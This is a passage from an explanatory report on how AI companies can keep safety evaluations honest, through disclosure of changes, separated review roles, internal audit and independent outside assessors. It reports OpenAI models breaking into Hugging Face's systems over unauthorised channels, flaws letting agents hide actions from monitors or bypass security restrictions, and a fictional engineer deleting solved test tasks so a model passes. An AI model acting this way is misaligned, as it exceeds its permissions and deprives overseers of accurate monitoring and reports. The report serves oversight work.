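Zhu's proposal doesn't include a line on how a change affects current models. That line would be the most useful one to a board or regulator, because it shows whether the change also allows a particular release that the old version would have blocked.

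A redline would satisfy the proposed duty because it marks every edit. When Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes. By the strict measure, the two written accounts published with it disclosed only three. But a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and in that case it didn't make clear whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the framework. After a complete rewrite, a redline may consist almost entirely of deleted and inserted pages. A company should therefore also publish a list of material changes, and keep every old version online so that readers can check the list for omissions.

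Having to list changes might lead a company to write vaguer commitments from the start, since a promise to take "appropriate measures" never needs a visible amendment. The company might also put off useful corrections to avoid publishing the word "weaker". Regulators could reduce the first problem by requiring specific thresholds, and the second by making clear that weakening a rule isn't an offence in itself. The company would also decide which changes were material and might leave out an awkward one, but an outsider with both versions could find the omission and ask for an explanation. The AI Office, which receives every update, could make this comparison under its existing powers.

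## Separating those who write a test from those who review it

Comparing two versions of a safety framework can reveal a weakened rule only after the company has adopted it. Separating roles can prevent such a change, because no single person can then edit a test, approve the edit and release the model. The engineer at the fictional company, working alone, deleted 16 solved tasks. A colleague who had to approve the deletion could have asked why it included none of the 148 failed tasks.

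### Six roles and the pairs to keep apart

| Role | Work | The same person should not |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the tasks, the scoring script and the proposed limit | Review the test, or build or tune the model |
| Operator | Runs the frozen test and keeps the logs | Have permission to edit the frozen files |
| Scorer | Applies the frozen script and grades disputed outputs | Build or tune the model |
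| Reviewer | Checks the test before the freeze and the results afterwards | Write, run or score the test, or earn a bonus for the launch |
| Amendment approver | Accepts or rejects each correction | Propose corrections, see the new model's results first, or decide on release |
| Decision-maker | Releases the model or holds it back | Amend the test, or appoint and dismiss the reviewer |

Some of these combinations do more damage than others. People who review their own tests tend to read what they meant to write, so they miss honest mistakes, and they can also hide deliberate ones. An engineer who approves their own corrections can pass off any deletion as an approved correction. A chief executive who can both change the limit and release the model can release one that failed the original limit without persuading anyone else.

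Letting one person run and score the test is less dangerous if the company uses locked scoring, in which a separate machine applies a clean copy of the frozen script.

### Approval, reporting lines and the power to stop a release

Two-person approval is easy to enforce for files, because most software for managing code can block a change to the frozen tasks or scoring script until a second account approves it. The setting has to cover administrators and AI agents too, since an administrator who can turn it off temporarily can make the edit alone. The approver should also write down what they checked, such as "I applied the fault description to all 200 tasks and found 16 cases", because clicking a button isn't evidence of a review.

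A reviewer's approval adds little if the reviewer and the test's writer both work for the manager who wants to launch. Reviewers therefore need a reporting line that bypasses the product team. At an AI company, it should usually bypass the chief executive too, because they often make the release decision. A committee of directors who don't work at the company can appoint the reviewer, set their pay and budget, and approve any dismissal.

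The company also has to decide what happens when the reviewer objects. If the reviewer only gives advice, a late or missing review helps the people who want to release the model, but an absolute veto would let one mistaken person block a safe product indefinitely. A reasonable middle course is to require the reviewer's signature for release unless the board overrules the reviewer in writing.

A record of dissent preserves what the reviewer thought before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. The reviewer writes an opinion before the release meeting, staff attach it unedited to the report, and the decision-maker answers each objection in writing. At the fictional company, the reviewer could write: "The model solved all 16 deleted tasks, and nobody has checked the 148 it failed. I would hold the release until someone has." The company can deposit a hash of the opinion with the frozen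 record, so that any later softening can be detected. None of this works if staff expect retaliation for dissenting.

### A minimum version for a small team

A company with five employees can't fill six roles with six people, but it can keep the most damaging pairs apart with three people and one outsider:

1. One person writes, runs and scores the test, using a locked script.
2. A colleague who didn't write the test or tune the model reviews it before the freeze and approves or rejects every amendment.
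3. The founder decides on release but has no permission to edit the test files.
4. An outsider, such as an independent director or a university researcher, holds the hash of the frozen test and receives any dissent directly from the person who wrote it.

In a team this small, the author's complaints may reveal which tasks the new model solved, so the colleague should check every task for each fault the author reports. If even the colleague works on the model, the outsider has to do the review. The team might spend a day or two on all of this, mostly reading the tasks.

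### Three lines of defence

Larger companies in banking and aviation often divide responsibility for risk under the three lines of defence, also called the three-lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could use it.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product and their managers, up to the executive in charge of research or technology. They own the risks and have to manage them. The second line is risk, legal and compliance staff, who both help and challenge the builders. The third line is internal audit, a team that works independently of management and tells the board whether the other staff are managing risk properly. Outside auditors and regulators provide additional oversight.

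An internal audit function is a permanent part of a company with its own head, usually called the chief audit executive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this from the looser use of "internal audit" for any check a company carries out on itself. An AI safety team that tests its employer's model is doing an internal audit only in the looser sense.

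At the fictional company, the engineer and the launch manager belong to the first line. A risk officer in the second line would approve or reject the deletion of the 16 tasks. An internal auditor would pick several past amendments, ask for the blind audit behind each one and tell the board if one is missing, but wouldn't rescore the test. Schuett's main reason for giving part-time directors their own source inside the company is that they depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them.

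Many AI companies have teams for technical safety, ethics or policy, but Schuett advises against simply making them the second line, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A safety researcher who designs a test, helps to fix the model and then reviews the result is doing the work of both the first and second lines.

The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew it said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. Several studies link it to stronger controls and better fraud detection. One survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany also found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this is weak evidence because the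 sample was small and the survey measured only perceived risk.

Schuett reports four ways in which the lines fail, taken from a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto: builders earn more by taking risks than by reducing them, second-line staff sit too close to the people they are meant to challenge, they often lack the skill to challenge them, and the quality of internal audit depends on the individuals in it. Other critics object that several layers of review create a false sense of security, because everyone assumes that someone else has checked. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the builders show them.

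### JPMorgan's new risk model

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank's separate group for reviewing risk models approved a bad one in January 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

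JPMorgan limited such positions partly through value at risk (VaR), which it used to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January the growing position pushed the investment office over its own VaR limit and the whole bank over its limit for several days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the investment office began using a new VaR model, which cut its reported risk by about half. The breach ended even though the traders hadn't reduced the position, and they later enlarged it.

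The unit that had breached the limit had also produced the new model. Its staff may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated their risk, but they pressed the bank's Model Review Group to finish quickly, and the group approved the new model after only limited tests against past results. JPMorgan's own task force, which reported on the losses in 2013, found some evidence that the pressure had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. The reviewers knew this and asked for automation, but the investment office never finished it.

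In May the bank found errors in the model and went back to the old one. It had reported an average VaR of $67 million for the investment office in the first quarter, and it corrected the figure to $129 million. One elementary error was in a spreadsheet that measured how much a rate had moved. It divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average (105) but only 4.8% of the sum (210). The task force thought this error probably halved the measured volatility, but it couldn't say exactly how much the error had lowered the VaR.

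The reviewers didn't write the model or trade the position, so an organisation chart would have shown proper separation, but they lacked the time to test the model and the authority to insist on repairs before anyone used it. If builders can meet a condition after approval, they can easily forget it once the approval has solved their problem. Reviewers at an AI company should therefore refuse to sign until staff have made the repair, and should run the old and new scoring side by side for long enough to explain the difference. A change that halves a risk figure during a breach deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary correction, even when everyone involved believes in it.

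### Effective challenge in bank guidance

US bank regulators had already called for the missing safeguard, "effective challenge" of the models that banks rely on, in guidance known as SR 11-7. They issued it in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan approved its model. SR 11-7 is still widely cited, but three agencies rescinded it on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with new guidance, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

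The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains the idea, defining effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". JPMorgan's reviewers were formally independent but lacked the standing to make the investment office complete its repairs.

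The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to govern those systems under their general risk practices. An AI company can borrow the definition, but it can't claim that doing so meets a banking rule.

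In the new guidance, the agencies state that the quality of a review depends more on its rigour and effectiveness than on how a bank organises its risk staff. JPMorgan's experience supports this, since it had the structure without the rigour. But the agencies also warn of conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them, so an AI company shouldn't read the guidance as permission to let people review the tests they write.

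The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank tells the people affected and limits the use. That is sensible for a forecasting model that the bank can withdraw the next day. It would be a poor rule for releasing an AI model with dangerous abilities, because someone will always consider the launch urgent, and users may do lasting harm before reviewers finish. A developer also can't take back a model's weights once it has released them for download.

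### The Bradley tests and the Pentagon's test office

Reviewers inside an organisation depend on its leaders for their standing. The US Congress tried to establish military testers' standing by law instead, partly because of a dispute over the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier the Army introduced in the early 1980s.

James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the Secretary of Defense, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat. The Army's own laboratory controlled the tests. Burton accused it of making them too easy, for instance by filling fuel tanks with water and loading inert ammunition, so that a hit couldn't set off the fires and explosions that kill crews. He later made these charges in his book *The Pentagon Wars* (1993). The Army argued that its engineers would learn little from a vehicle that burns out after one shot, and that inert loads let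 them study the damage step by step.

A designer can learn more about where fragments travel inside the hull from a vehicle that survives, but a soldier needs to know what happens when the fuel and ammunition are real. The problem was that the Army wanted to buy the Bradley and also chose what the tests would measure. After tests with fully loaded vehicles, the Army added armour and put liners inside the hull to catch fragments.

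In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring live-fire tests before a covered system goes into full production. The military must configure the system for combat, load it with fuel and explosives, and fire at it with weapons it is likely to face in combat. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test only by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Army could therefore no longer drop the hardest condition by itself. An AI company could likewise name one condition that its testers may not relax without telling the board, such as testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

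Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and the office later took over live-fire tests. The director needs the Senate's confirmation, reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and sends Congress an annual report. The services can't start operational tests of major systems until the director approves the plan, and they normally can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate. The law also generally bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a system their company built.

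A law can protect an office's powers without ensuring that it has enough staff to use them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, but its legal duties stayed the same. He said that the office performed redundant functions and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Congress had required the office to have a director, a direct reporting line and the power to approve test plans, but it hadn't required enough staff to review those plans.

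Even a weakened legal office has advantages over a company committee. Congress would have to vote to abolish it, and outsiders could criticise the cut because the Pentagon announced it. An AI company could halve its review team without telling anyone. It could reduce that risk by promising a minimum number of reviewers or hours for each evaluation and requiring board approval for any reduction.

### Review inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

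OpenAI's internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group, cannot stop a release, because leadership can act without it. But in the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This comes close to a record of dissent, though the summary needn't include the views of anyone who was outvoted.

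Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, helps to change it and shares the final decision with the chief executive. By the standards of the table above, that is too many roles for one person. This is partly offset because the board approves policy changes and 200 or more employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so any of them might notice a missing result. Their access is more useful if the company also records their objections.

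Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning level. The plan goes for approval to bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework doesn't specify who sits on each council, which council makes the final decision, or whether members may review tests that their own teams wrote.

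Outsiders can't verify much of this for any of the three companies. They don't know how often reviewers objected, how long reviewers had to read the evidence, who sets reviewers' pay or whether anyone overruled them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can stop its own release, but outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer forced the decision or executives reached it themselves. A company could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets by publishing yearly counts of reviews, objections and overruled objections.

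Internal audit could check the rest, but it seems to play little part so far. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside model testing and information security certificates were common, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance or compliance with the safety frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues similarly gave seven of twelve frameworks a score of zero for internal audit. The EU's Code of Practice pushes companies towards internal audit by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage the gravest risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories may choose who does the assessment and how the function is organised.

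### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of separate review is delay. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check one hacking task, checking all 200 takes about 67 hours, or two working days for four people. That is manageable if the release schedule allows for it, but hard to fit in when the launch is three days away. Freezing the tests helps because reviewers can do most of the reading before the model is ready.

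Audits of the model itself are the slowest and most expensive, and Gomez and colleagues expect their findings to go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways to get around a model's safeguards. Audits of governance, such as who approved a change and who could override it, cost less, rarely delay a release and stay valid for longer. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would be unable to correct a bad approval until after two or three more releases. A short check of the approval record at every release, with a deeper audit once a year, would be a better use of scarce auditors' time.

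It is easier to pay for reviewers' time than to find reviewers with the right expertise. Few people can judge whether a hacking task is realistic, and most of them would rather build tests than check other people's. A company can rotate staff, so that those who wrote the biology tests this year review the hacking tests next year. But a reviewer may go easy on a colleague who will soon review their work. Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement where a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The company can then keep its most sensitive information with its own staff.

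Reviewers will usually know the system less well than its authors do. They may ask for pointless changes or accept a confident explanation that someone closer to the work would have doubted. Read access to the tasks, logs and transcripts helps, because reviewers who see only a summary depend on the author to tell them what went wrong. Reviewers need little technical knowledge to ask some of the most important questions, such as why an engineer deleted only solved tasks.

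Schuett adds that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, however the company is organised. Auditors eat in the same canteen as the people they audit, may hold shares in the company and may hope for a better job there. A fixed term and a ban on moving straight into the product team would weaken these ties, but would also make the post less attractive to the few people qualified for it.

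## Bringing in reviewers from outside the company

An outside reviewer has no job at the company to lose, but may still depend on it for fees, data and future work. Suppose the fictional company's launch manager hires a testing firm to review the 19.6% result. The manager gives the firm the shortened file of 184 tasks, asks it only to confirm the score, and keeps the right to approve its report. The firm, which has not seen the 16 deleted tasks, correctly reports that the model solved 36 of 184. The company then announces that independent experts have confirmed its pass.

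The manager controlled who did the review, who paid for it, what the reviewers saw, which question they answered and what they could publish. AI companies that bring in outside reviewers usually control most of these too.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how selection and payment affect reviewers comes from India. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to have a private firm measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half followed new rules:

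1. Each factory got an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories that followed them also reduced their pollution.

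Some auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules. This suggests that the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or character. But the trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

Much like a Gujarat factory, an AI company that has a model tested for dangerous abilities chooses and pays the tester, and it wants the result to fall below a limit.

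The re-checks would be the easiest part of the trial to copy. A second organisation could rescore a random sample of saved transcripts or rerun some of the tasks. If a regulator re-checked one in five reports at random, a reviewer who had written five false reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one re-checked. Central payment is also feasible. Developers could pay into a fund that a regulator or industry body would use to hire reviewers.

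Random assignment is harder because there are few reviewers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Fewer still could judge a hacking or biology test. But even a random draw among three qualified organisations would stop a company from always picking the most lenient one.

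Other differences matter more. Two technicians with standard equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two AI evaluators may get very different scores because one used better tools or allowed more attempts. A failed re-check is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty in an AI evaluation than in a pollution audit. An AI evaluator may also need to study how a company trains its models, which could reveal more trade secrets than measuring smoke does. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a factory, while an AI company can often ignore an unwelcome review.

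### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside an AI company with access to its staff, models and records. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. According to NPR, their existing partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

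In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. That objection seems right. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation fee, but a damaging report could hurt sales of the tools it helps to promote. Nobody has shown that this conflict of interest has influenced Accenture's work. Anthropic acknowledges that the field hasn't settled its standards for funding, access and reporting, and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

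Refusing payment removes only some of a reviewer's conflicts of interest. METR takes no fee from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

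Evaluators who depend on a company for access have an incentive to soften their reports, much like auditors who depend on fees, because they may not be invited back after a harsh one. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by its findings.

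*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and using standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and could benefit if auditing grows.

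### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and they communicated through unauthorised channels.

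METR and Redwood planned to spend two days investigating on site at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI withheld the missing transcripts on purpose. But if the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its conclusions would have rested on an incomplete record.

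The team was also too small to read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had three researchers, who left much of the analysis to AI agents. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The researchers wrote in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than people and were much less reliable. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. So a company can hand over every transcript and still get a shallow review if it allows only a few days for the work.

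In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, though they worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this.

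Outsiders who see only the finished model would have had little chance of finding such flaws. Sometimes they don't get to test the finished version at all. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test whether GPT-5.5's safeguards worked in their final configuration. Even if AISI's findings on earlier configurations were sound, they couldn't establish that the released product was safe.

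Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. They point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

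### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly findings about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | A baseline for all developers of leading models; matches the best current practice |
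| AAL-2 | Findings about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Findings that take fewer of the company's statements for granted and cover more of its systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

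An auditor at AAL-1 could easily miss the 16 deleted tasks, because the company supplies the task file. An auditor could rule out all significant deception of this kind only at AAL-4, but checking one particular claim doesn't require that level. If the fictional company had deposited a hash of its frozen test, even an auditor with two days and no access to the model could discover that the file had changed.

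An audit can also go out of date within days if the company modifies the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They want audits to cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, because a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal that an executive had overruled a reviewer.

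### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four assessors, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four focus largely on alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers intend. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

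| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
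| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.)

These assessors will see far more than an outsider normally does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one internal-only model, raw records of models' reasoning, and many transcripts from past training and testing. But Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

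The scope of the agreements is a bigger obstacle to catching altered evaluations than the level of access. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If someone deleted solved tasks from a hacking test or reinterpreted a threshold, the change would fall outside all four assignments. Transluce comes closest because it reviews the company's tests, but only those for alignment. A longer assessment planned for early 2027 should also cover how test results affect release decisions.

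Goodfire's arrangement looks more like technical help than an audit. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent review.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will have access to confidential information, but a company could use the same power to exclude a harsh critic. This would be harder if the company had to give written reasons for each refusal and the reviewing organization could publish the number of refusals.

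### Apollo's complaint about scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving Apollo the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as only part of one model's training.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that someone was trying to influence the company's decisions while talks were open. OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong, and neither side identified a request that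 OpenAI had refused.

The scope matters because of what Apollo is supposed to establish. It is assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single counterexample can disprove the claim about training, but supporting it requires examining much of the training record. If training had encouraged deception in five separate places and Apollo saw a random tenth of the records, it would miss all five about 59% of the time. If OpenAI chose which tenth to show, Apollo couldn't calculate the odds. Nightingale, another AI safety nonprofit, concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

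OpenAI may nevertheless be keeping to its contract. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limited access to particular claims, models and periods, and allowed OpenAI to withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. A company can keep to such an agreement and still fall short of a promise to treat assessors like employees.

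Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't see what Apollo asked for and what it got. Transluce's agreement offers a remedy, since Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If both sides had kept a similar public log from the start, readers could have checked Meinke's complaint against it. Apollo plans to publish the questions it couldn't assess, but nobody has given a date for its final report.

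### Who controls the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon backed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

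Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. New evaluators are probably the least able to resist this. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

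The terms evaluators accepted in 2026 varied a good deal. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their pilot study of its monitoring and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Transluce's later agreement is better. OpenAI can still request redactions, but Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings.

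Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't withhold a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had loosened a threshold after seeing the result. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no document showing it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours but makes conversations with staff much less useful for exposing tampering. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates.

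Companies need to read a draft before publication because outsiders make mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, provided it has a fixed end. However, a company could use its comments to soften the conclusions. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions.

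Readers have to take the evaluators' word for that. If reviewers deposited a hash of each draft before showing the draft to the company, a third party could later verify the draft and compare it with the published version.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see and publish. An embedded evaluator may learn training methods that cost a great deal to develop, and could take them to a rival. A report describing an unfixed gap in a monitoring system would help attackers and perhaps the monitored models. Each additional person with access to a model's weights also makes them harder to protect from theft.

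Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Employees may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. An evaluator who can work for only one company also depends more on that company, which recreates the incentive that the Gujarat trial removed.

Redaction is hardest when a trade secret is also evidence of risk. For example, a new training method might explain both a model's commercial success and its tendency to deceive. If the company redacts the method, readers may not understand why the reviewers are worried.

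Even so, the companies' argument is a better reason to restrict details than to restrict conclusions. A reviewer at the fictional company could report that staff reversed the verdict by deleting 16 solved tasks after the run, without helping anyone copy the model or attack a server.

Other industries already manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An AI company could show its most sensitive records to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those auditors could then tell the rest of the team whether the records supported the company's claims.

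Someone also has to settle disputes about redactions. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or go to the committee directly. That is better than leaving the decision to the manager whose work is under review, but the committee still belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. An arbitrator both sides chose before the review would be more independent.

### Standards, bills and the White House accord

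AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio followed the standard when it disclosed that it had only four business days to test Astra, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure gave readers a reason to be cautious about the results.

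Evaluators have little power to enforce better conditions by themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 approached the problem differently. Under SB 813, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection against lawsuits. That would give companies a strong reason to seek a review, but also a reason to choose the most lenient reviewer. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Under both bills, a company could still choose and pay its own auditor,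 so neither reproduces the main features of the Gujarat trial.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also repeat a random sample of audits, which would be similar to Gujarat's re-checks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed it in September 2026, and the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support this commitment. But the accord is voluntary, runs to one page and doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews. The fictional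 company's launch manager could arguably count the review of 184 tasks as independent evaluation under this pledge.

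## Protecting staff who report an altered evaluation

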